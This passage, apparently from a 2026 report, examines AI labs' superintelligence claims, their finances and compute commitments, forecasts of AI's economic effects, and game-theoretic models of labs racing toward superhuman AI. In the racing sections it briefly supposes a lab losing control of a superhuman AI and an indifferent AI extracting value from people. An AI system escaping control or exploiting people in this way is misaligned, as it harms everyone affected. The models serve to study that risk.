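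Politicians have limited time, so a hearing about rogue superintelligence leaves less of it for faulty welfare software. But critics would need examples of laws that failed because legislators were occupied with extinction risk to show that one concern crowds out the other. The Hugging Face break-in also fits the argument badly, because it was a present harm to a real company. A law requiring companies to let outsiders test their systems could help with both kinds of danger.

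### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their main essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world without behaving like a separate species. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan said that "we're not AI skeptics" and that he took the companies racing towards recursive self-improvement seriously.

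Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Models gain abilities, companies turn the abilities into products, early users try the products, and organisations then rearrange themselves to make full use of them. He expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly started, even in software. He gives the example of factories switching to electricity. Owners at first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power to any part of a building, which let them lay out factories around the assembly line. This change also involved new training and new labour laws.

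Slow steps limit how much AI can speed up other jobs, as they do with AI research. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. By that estimate, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast.

Reliability is another obstacle. A company can hand tasks over to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of them, but if the agent has the same success rate and fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose dramatically in models released over about two years, while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

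He rejects a race to AGI because he thinks no single laboratory advance will produce most of the economic gains. If he is right, the companies have misjudged how quickly the money will come, but they need not have lied. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but organisations to change slowly. They think many AI chief executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Some critics think even this view concedes too much. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education, rejects the label "normal technology" altogether.

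### When AGI had a price

OpenAI and Microsoft had to attach consequences to the term "AGI" in their contract. In 2019 OpenAI wanted money for computing but didn't want a single corporation to own AGI, so it licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The two companies kept changing how they would recognise AGI and what would happen if they did.

| Date | How the companies would recognise AGI | What Microsoft would lose |
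|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter definition, applied by its non-profit board | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology from then on |
| 2023 | Systems able to earn early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion | The same rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, confirmed by an independent panel | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, some exclusive rights and access to secret research methods, but not the models, which it could use until 2032 |
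| April 2026 | The contract no longer depends on it | Nothing |

The profit definition was strange because a company might have met it by earning $100 billion from advertising, but not by curing cancer and giving the treatment away. It also set a very high bar. At its 2024 revenue, OpenAI would have needed 29 years to make $100 billion in profit, even with no costs.

Willison records that in February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said the definition and the process hadn't changed. Two months later they dropped the clause. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, up to a limit, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

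The early clause supports the sceptics to some extent. Microsoft probably gave up little by accepting it in 2019, when AGI looked remote, and it helped OpenAI reassure its staff and the public that investors wouldn't own the most powerful systems. The later bargaining fits the sceptics' view less well. If both companies had thought AGI was fiction, Microsoft would have had little reason to want payments that would continue after AGI arrived, especially once a panel could block an opportunistic declaration. Microsoft may have thought a valid declaration was possible before 2030. But OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud companies, so we can't tell from the final terms exactly what either side believed about AGI.

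### Testing the view against private conduct

A company that only needed a story would spend heavily on publicity and as little as it could on research. Anthropic spent about three times as much on research computing as on marketing in the first half of 2026. This is evidence against outright cynicism, but the company could still be mistaken. The office-rental company WeWork also spent money on its actual business, leasing buildings, while telling investors a grand story.

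The labs also keep their newest models and research data to themselves, which counts against the sceptical view, since a promoter would want to show off its best work. But withholding a model can be good publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI let reporters try a text generator that it called too dangerous to release in full. According to Merchant, the announcement drew more interest than anything since the company's founding, and a month later OpenAI announced that it would start taking investors' money. It released the full model that November.

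Anthropic's conduct over the Riemann hypothesis looks different. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stated that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. Claude helped prove the hypothesis in November. Anthropic certainly wanted attention for the August result, but it didn't exaggerate what the model could do.

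The private messages of OpenAI's founders contain evidence for and against this view. In emails that no investor was meant to see, they worried about who would control AGI. But in November 2015 Musk also advised his colleagues to write OpenAI's launch announcement for the general public, because there was "a lot of value" in having people root for them. He suggested linking to a longer version for recruits.

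Anthropic's prospectus is harder for the sceptics to explain, because the company's stated purpose includes no mention of AGI or superintelligence. If investors were mainly buying a story about superintelligence, the company should have put that story at the centre of the largest share offering ever. Its plan to have AI build better AI does, however, express a similar hope in plainer words.

### Paid use and the mathematics of 2026

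When Merchant wrote his report in 2024, he could fairly say that most AI companies lacked a clear business model. OpenAI and Anthropic then expected combined revenue of a little over $4 billion a year. By July 2026 their combined revenue had reached about $100 billion a year. Customers don't pay that much for a story about the future, so the companies are selling something useful today. The revenue doesn't show that superintelligence is coming, or that the companies will ever earn back what they have spent.

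Narayanan and Kapoor can accept most of this, since they expect people to adopt useful products. The speed fits their view less well, because customers have increased their spending on AI much faster than factory owners adopted electric power. But surveys still show little change in how many people companies employ, which is consistent with their distinction between buying a tool and reorganising work around it.

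The year's results in mathematics are a bigger problem for Bender and Hanna's view. In July an AI model settled a question that had been open since 1939, and mathematicians had verified the answer by the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). In November a proof written by Claude settled the Riemann hypothesis. A program checked every step, so the proof's correctness doesn't depend on whether Claude understood it. A Quanta Magazine reporter who had covered technology hype for years expected to find that AI had a few niche uses in mathematics, but after months of reporting he concluded that fundamental change was coming.

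The November proof makes it harder to defend Narayanan's July claim that AI was nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science. But he also argued that AI does best when success is easy to verify, and a proof that a computer can check is among the easiest things to verify.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), he, Kapoor and their colleagues tested AI on work that is harder to check. They gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors reviewed the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the reviewers rejected both papers the agents wrote. Two cases are a small sample, researchers may undervalue approaches unlike their own, and labs have released stronger models since. Still, the result suggests that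 success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to less well-defined research.

### A useful story that people believe

John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said in 1973 that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence" when he was "trying to get money for a summer study". He also believed in what the term described, and he spent the rest of his career working on it.

Some founders of today's AI companies, such as Shane Legg of DeepMind, believed in AGI and worried about it years before there was much money in it. At that time, such views were more likely to embarrass researchers than to make them rich.

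Merchant calls it "immaterial" whether the people at OpenAI believe in the risks, because the risks serve as marketing either way. That is a fair point about why investors paid so much, but belief matters more for predicting what a company will do next. A cynic would drop the goal of superintelligence once ordinary products made enough money, while a believer might keep spending on it after investors lost interest. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept the goal even though their ordinary products now sell very well, but they also still need outside money, so their behavior doesn't yet show which explanation is right.

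A warning can be true even if the person giving it has a selfish motive. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Amodei, Altman and Musk may support a slowdown for selfish reasons, but they think dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

A profitable story can spread without anyone lying. Founders who really expect superintelligence tend to describe it more convincingly, so they raise more money, recruit ambitious researchers more easily, and build larger companies than founders with more modest expectations. After several rounds of this, believers will run most of the largest labs, even if their forecasts are no better than anyone else's.

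## Whether the spending can be repaid and who keeps the gains

People who sincerely expect superintelligence can still lose their investors' money. Most of the money for chips and data centres comes from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which draws on their quarterly results, puts their combined capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier.

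| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the year's total is nearly three times that of two years earlier. Some of that spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion includes spending on its delivery business, and its cloud division spent only $51.1 billion.

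These companies used to pay for data centres easily with cash from their other businesses. But their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that shares in Google's parent, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day after its results. Customers still want the capacity. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Fitzgerald counted how often Amazon and Google mentioned superintelligence when presenting their results, and found no mentions.

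The companies have promised to spend much more in future. Google alone reported $924 billion of purchase commitments and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Reported commitments across the industry exceed $3 trillion, but this total counts some money twice. For example, Anthropic has promised to pay Google for computing, and Google has promised to pay its suppliers for the equipment that will provide it.

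### The labs' accounts

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its net loss was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Nearly all of the difference between the two losses comes from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares.

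Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion on these terms, and the shares it could take instead of repayment become worth $5 billion. The company now owes something worth $5 billion, so its accountants record a $4 billion loss, although no cash has left the company. Existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company, but it can still pay its bills. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in those six months.

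Ed Zitron, a writer known for his scepticism about AI companies' finances, made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion and spent $34 billion. Its operating loss was therefore $20.92 billion, while its net loss came to $60.4 billion. Most of the gap between the two losses again came from changes in the value of investors' holdings. The operating loss, however, reflected real spending, on a larger scale than Anthropic's.

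The most recent quarter shows the same contrast. OpenAI's figures come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report on investor documents. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Adjusted operating result, before staff share awards | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |
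| Result after share awards | loss of $0.6 billion | loss of about $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's loss after share awards also includes $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of sales, down from $1.50 in the previous quarter, but its forecasts have been unreliable. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that in October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

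According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in the two Colossus clusters of its competitor xAI, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Bloomberg had reported that xAI had revenue of $107 million and a net loss of $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025. At $15 billion a year, the rent could bring in about 35 times xAI's revenue at that quarter's rate. A lab that expected whoever built superintelligence first to take all the gains would be unlikely to rent its clusters to a rival unless it had more chips than it could use or badly needed the cash.

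### What Anthropic has promised to pay

News reports have given very different figures for Anthropic's computing contracts, partly because the company kept signing more and partly because the figures cover different things.

| Reported total | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Spending with six partners over a decade, from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September |
| $630 billion | Seven large contracts described in the October prospectus |
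| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's wider count from the same prospectus |
| $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November |

The Reuters figure appears in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026), and the $630 billion is Tully's sum. The wider count can be reproduced from Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), which lists $265.6 billion of minimum purchases, $321.4 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of June, and about $245 billion of agreements signed or changed later. These add up to $832 billion, although some of Anthropic's categories overlap.

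Anthropic doesn't owe all of the $895.4 billion in commitments now, and may never owe some of it. About $214 billion either depends on conditions, such as suppliers finding finance, or falls under contracts that can still be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed value, which it leaves out of the total. The firmest commitment is at least $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026).

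When Anthropic's compute payments fall due matters more than their $900.9 billion total. The company must pay $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

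Anthropic can afford the first few years of spending. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan. Its November listing then raised $81.3 billion. Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of that, and seven business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Together with the September funds, this comes to about $250 billion. Covering its spending in the 2030s will take much higher sales.

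Justifying Anthropic's share price will also require much more revenue. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%, to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. The listing valued it at $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic would need $540 billion to $700 billion, eight to ten times its present rate.

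### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Much of the money moves between companies that invest in and buy from one another, which critics call circular finance. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain, mainly because its Anthropic shares had risen in value. Google and Nvidia were among the seven partners that bought stock at the listing.

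An example shows why this worries people. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, and it owns part of the lab, but no outside customer has paid either company. Both do well if customers pay the lab later, but if they don't, the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost it $4 billion to make for worthless shares.

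Money circulating between AI companies and their investors and suppliers seems to matter much more for OpenAI than for Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue covered only 38% of its costs, so investors supplied most of the rest. About half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, one of those investors, and 9% of its revenue came from Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor. Anthropic received $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and its suppliers probably didn't provide much of it, because it has many customers.

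Because of these ties, one company's failure could spread to others. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would lose a large customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time. Broadcom, which works with Google on its chips, has guaranteed $29 billion of the debt used to finance chips that Anthropic leases. Property developers also rely on Anthropic's promise to pay rent when they borrow. Global Data Center Hub points out that some of Anthropic's power and building contracts last 20 years, while its equipment leases from Broadcom last five. A gas plant built for one tenant would be hard to repurpose if that tenant left.

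### What a year of spending has to earn

The big four's spending in 2026 will be about $730 billion. To recover it over *n* years and also earn a yearly return *r*, they need this much gross profit each year:

yearly gross profit = spending × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Repaying the spending with a 10% return over five years would take about $193 billion a year in gross profit, which here means sales minus running costs such as electricity and staff, before subtracting the cost of the chips and buildings. If half of each dollar of sales is gross profit, the companies need $385 billion of extra sales a year.

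| Useful life of the assets | Sales needed at a 30% margin | At a 50% margin | At a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $978 billion | $587 billion | $419 billion |
| 5 years | $642 billion | $385 billion | $275 billion |
| 6 years | $559 billion | $335 billion | $239 billion |
| 8 years | $456 billion | $274 billion | $195 billion |

Google expects its servers and network equipment, about 65% of its technical investment, to last six years, and its data centres to last between seven and 40. If all four companies split their investment the same way and their buildings lasted 20 years, they would need only $278 billion of sales at a 50% margin. But a chip that still works may not earn much if newer ones do the same job using a third of the electricity, so it is also reasonable to consider a three-year life.

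The four companies also plan to keep spending beyond one year, and Fitzgerald expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027. If they spent $730 billion every year, by the fifth year they would need about $960 billion of gross profit, or $1.9 trillion of sales at a 50% margin. That is more than the $1.5 trillion that AI would earn by doing a tenth of the world's paid work at a quarter of the wage.

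OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined third-quarter sales were equivalent to $108 billion a year, and only part of that goes to the owners of the data centres. Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue. (Garfinkle's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing alone is larger than this total, so it probably includes other research costs.) If labs that spent the same share of revenue on computing were the only buyers of $385 billion of it, their customers would have to pay them $700 billion, but the four companies can also earn the money from other cloud customers and from advertising.

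On these numbers, the companies could plausibly recover what they spent in 2026, because demand for their cloud services is growing quickly from a large base. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The companies could recover five years of spending at the 2026 level only if AI became a large part of the world economy.

### How much AI might add to the economy

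Economists' forecasts of what AI will add range from about 1% over a decade to growth faster than any country has ever achieved. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made one of the lowest estimates in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied two numbers:

productivity gain = share of work that AI takes over × average cost saving on that work

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu combined a study that found AI could affect about 20% of work with another that suggested only 23% of such work would be worth automating within ten years. That left 4.6% of all work. In experiments with early chatbots, workers saved about 27% of their time, which came to a 14.4% saving in total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gave a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the decade.

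Applying Acemoglu's estimate to world output of about $120 trillion gives a gain of roughly $790 billion a year by the end of the decade. This is a stretch, because he studied only the United States. The big four would need more than $790 billion in gross profit to recover five years of spending at the 2026 rate. If he is right, they are building far too much, even if they keep the entire gain.

His result depends heavily on the share of work that employers automate. If they automated the whole 20% at the same saving, the gain would be 2.9%. If they automated all of it and halved its cost, the gain would be 10%. He left out most of the benefit from new products and scientific discoveries.

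Models that predict very fast growth start from those discoveries. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examined these models in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He defined "explosive" growth as more than 30% a year, a rate that would double the world economy about every two and a half years. In ordinary growth models, people produce new ideas, and the number of researchers can't rise much faster than the population. If AI can do the research, a richer economy can buy more AI researchers.

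If a doubling of technology doubles output and halves the cost of computing, an economy that spends the same share of its income on AI researchers can run four times as many. If the next doubling takes three times as much research as the last one did, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time, and growth will speed up. If it takes six times as much, it will arrive in one and a half times the time, and growth will slow down. So the forecast depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, though that increase built up over several doublings.

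Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, doubts that fast research would be enough, because slow tasks can hold back a whole economy just as they hold back a single project. If AI made some tasks free and the economy still needed the others in fixed proportions, output could rise at most to

new output ÷ old output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of spending on the automated tasks)

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and instantly available would raise output by only about 2%. Automating tasks that account for a third of all spending would raise output by half, and automating 95% would multiply it by 20. Most of the gain would therefore come when few tasks still needed people. These estimates depend heavily on how easily businesses are assumed to work around the tasks that remain slow. A drug company can't replace a clinical trial with more chemistry, but a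 bank may be able to drop an unnecessary form.

The data so far partly support each view. Acemoglu's assumption about what AI can do looks out of date, since the best agent's score on the freelance projects described earlier rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence for the research loop, at least in software. But the wider economy looks much as Jones would expect. American productivity grew a little over 2% in 2025, which is above its 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019 but far from explosive growth. Unemployment was still close to 4% in November 2026.

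Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied 25,000 Danish workers and found that chatbots saved the workers about 3% of their time and had no measurable effect on their pay or hours. The chatbots predated capable agents, so the study provides little evidence about the newest systems.

Building data centres can also raise growth before AI makes anyone more productive, even if the centres turn out to be useless. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The United States imported much of the equipment, so the net effect on growth was smaller.

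### Who keeps the gains

Even if AI benefits the world enormously, the labs might make only modest profits. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimated that innovators in American businesses kept about 2.2% of the economic surplus from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Economic surplus is the value an innovation creates for buyers and sellers beyond what it costs to supply. Innovators captured about 7% of it at first, but competition then reduced their extra profit by about a fifth each year. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

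AI companies could recover their spending even if they kept little of the surplus, because Nordhaus measured only profit above the ordinary return on capital. A data-centre owner can earn its 10% and keep none of the surplus. His finding is a greater problem for share prices. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is many times what investors have put into the company, so buyers must expect large profits above the ordinary return. If those profits were 2.2% of the surplus, Anthropic's own innovations would have to be worth about $68 trillion to the world.

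With a 10% discount rate and world output growing at 3%, that is a permanent gain of about 4% of world output, six times Acemoglu's estimate for all of AI. A gain that large is possible if AI transforms the economy. Otherwise, Anthropic has to keep a far larger share of the gains than innovators usually do.

Open-weight models make it harder for labs to recover their development spending. If an equally good free model arrives about three months after each new one, a lab has only that long to charge extra for its lead. A model that cost $3 billion to develop would then have to earn $1 billion a month above its running costs to break even. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may already have forced Anthropic to lower its own prices.

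Cheap models hurt chip owners much less than they hurt labs, because the models still need chips to run on. A hospital that replaced Claude with Kimi could run Kimi on Amazon's machines. The profit would move from the lab to the hospital and the cloud company. This may be one reason Amazon and Google invest in labs and also rent computing to those labs' competitors. Nvidia has done even better, with a gross margin above 70% in 2025, because few other chips could do the same job.

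There is also good reason to think a few companies will keep much more than 2%. Nordhaus's figure is an average across innovations ranging from tractors to drugs, and some innovators in the period he studied, such as Microsoft, did far better. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that AI tends towards concentration because larger companies can spread the high cost of training a frontier model over more customers, and also learn from their use. Few newcomers could match $900 billion of contracts. If AI comes to do most of the research, whoever owns the most computing power might also stay ahead in a way that earlier innovators could not.

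Current profits don't settle who will keep the gains. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of 15% in the third quarter, when customers wanted more computing than anyone could supply. Shortages raise prices, and this one will end when new data centres open. Prices will be a better test once capacity is plentiful. If the leading labs can still charge several times what it costs to run their models, there will be a strong case that the gains will be concentrated among them.

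Who keeps the gains also depends on which tasks AI can't do. If Jones is right, people who do those tasks could become much better paid, because everyone else's progress would depend on them. If AI can do nearly everything, most of the income would go to the owners of chips, land and energy, unless governments taxed it and shared it out.

### Why a company may invest at poor odds

A company can have a good reason to invest even if it expects to lose money, because staying out may cost it more. It should invest if

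chance that AI succeeds × (gain from taking part + loss from being left behind) > cost

Suppose a data-centre programme costs $100 billion and has a 30% chance of producing $250 billion. On average it returns $75 billion, so it looks like a bad investment. But suppose the company would lose $150 billion of its existing business if it stayed out and AI succeeded. Investing then has a 30% chance of making the company $400 billion better off than staying out, counting both the gain and the avoided loss. That chance is worth $120 billion, so the company should invest. If the chance of success were 20%, it would be worth only $80 billion, and the company should stay out and accept the risk of being left behind.

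Google is close to this situation. Its search business brought in $63.4 billion in the third quarter, or about $250 billion a year. But search growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12%, and Chittum reports that investors fear AI is taking Google's customers. Losing a fifth of that revenue would cost Google about $50 billion a year. Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that the risk of building too slowly was higher. Both companies can survive a large mistake because they have other profitable businesses.

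OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business to fall back on, but their shareholders can't lose more than they put in. If a lab fails, its landlords, lenders and suppliers bear the remaining losses. This makes a risky expansion more attractive to the lab than to the people it has promised to pay.

At a New York Times conference in December 2025, Amodei said a lab has to order computing years before it knows how much revenue it will bring, according to EconoTimes. A lab that orders too little loses customers to competitors, he said, while one that orders too much may not be able to pay. He said Anthropic planned for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expected to beat about nine times in ten. Outsiders can't check those forecasts, and nobody has much experience predicting the growth of a company that grew more than tenfold in a year.

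Anthropic recently bought too little computing capacity in advance. It told investors that it had underestimated its needs in the past, and in the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term capacity that cost significantly more than its long-term contracts. It has since made itself much more vulnerable to the opposite mistake of committing to too much, because about half of the spending it has promised falls after 2030, and nobody knows what customers will pay by then for an hour of an AI's work.

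## Whether racing serves the racers when the danger is shared

A lab that loses control of a superhuman AI could hurt everyone, including more careful competitors, whereas one that spends too much on data centres mostly hurts its own investors and lenders. Each racer gets the full benefit of hurrying but bears only part of the danger, so two sensible players may both race even though they would be better off if neither did.

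### A game with two players

Suppose two players, either labs or countries, are building superhuman AI. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets 20, because some of the benefits spread. A catastrophe leaves both with 0. Each player can race or be cautious. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but a player that races alone has an 80% chance. The chance of catastrophe is 0 if neither races, *r* if one does, and 2*r* if both do.

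The average payoffs are:

- both cautious: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 each
- racing alone: (1 − r) × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) = 84 × (1 − r)
- cautious while the other races: (1 − r) × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 36 × (1 − r)
- both racing: 60 × (1 − 2r) each

At a risk of 5% per racer, a player can expect:

| | The other is cautious | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Being cautious | 60 | 34.2 |
| Racing | 79.8 | 54 |

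Each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 54, although each would have got 60 if both had been cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If both are being cautious and one switches to racing, that player gains 19.8 and the other loses 25.8.

Against a cautious rival, caution is the better choice when 60 is more than 84 × (1 − *r*), which means *r* is above 24 ÷ 84, or about 28.6%. Against a racing rival, caution is better when 36 × (1 − *r*) is more than 60 × (1 − 2*r*), which gives the same threshold. At 25% per racer, just below the threshold, both still race, the total risk is 50%, and each player can expect only 30.

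The threshold depends on how bad it is to lose the race and how bad a catastrophe would be.

| Assumption | Risk per racer above which caution pays |
|---|---|
| Original game | 28.6% |
| The loser gets 60 instead of 20 | 13.0% |
| A catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0 | 13.0% |
| A catastrophe is worth −500 | 4.1% |
| A catastrophe leaves both players with 20 | 37.5% |

Sharing the benefits more widely therefore makes caution more attractive, and so does believing that extinction is much worse than defeat. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives a reason for less caution. An AI that cared nothing for people but wanted what they produce might keep taxing them instead of destroying them. Thompson expects the worst outcome only if the AI doesn't care about its future income and people can neither punish it nor escape to a rival AI. But this argument holds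 only if human work remains worth having, which is doubtful if machines can do it all more cheaply.

The players may also disagree about the danger. If one thinks each racer adds 5% to the risk and the other thinks 40%, the worried player holds back and the confident one races, with an 80% chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone.

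### More racers and better information

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. In the model, several teams of differing ability each decide how much safety work to do, and that work slows them down. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster.

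If all the teams know one another's abilities, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the leader can take only as much safety as its lead. If it is 0.3 ahead on a scale from 0 to 1 and takes more than 0.3 of safety, the second team can overtake it by taking less. With 0.3 of safety, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams minded losing to each other only half as much, the leader could take twice as much safety.

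Extra teams make this worse because the leader usually has a closer rival. If abilities are spread randomly over the scale, the best of two teams leads by a third of the scale on average, and the best of five by a sixth. The average chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. These percentages are artificial, since in the model a team that takes no precautions always causes a disaster, but the reason for the increase is plausible.

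More surprisingly, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and others' abilities. A team has more reason to cut safety if it knows it is nearly level with a rival, because it then knows that a small cut could decide the race. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect a pause between countries to be easier when it is unclear who is ahead.

Still, labs should not hide everything. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) studied two firms facing a common disaster and found that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. A lab that has agreed to slow down needs to know whether its rivals are slowing down too. Labs can learn a good deal from published benchmark rankings about how capable their rivals are, but almost nothing about whether a rival is holding back.

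### How much faster labs go when they compete

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much competition might speed up three labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, each lab divides its compute among serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

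In this model, a capable AI system is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety researchers gradually learn to reduce both dangers. A year of their work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay helps if this learning removes more danger than the extra months of exposure add.

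| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but no prize for being early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule limited to 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
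| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The difference between 18 and 69 months has two causes. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs, but each lab counts only its own loss, so it ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates. Economists call such harm to others an externality. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning it. If they all sped up equally, no lab's chance would improve, but each would still have a reason to go a little faster than the others.

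Gan combines these causes into a minimum reduction in danger that a lab requires before it will accept a month's delay:

minimum reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

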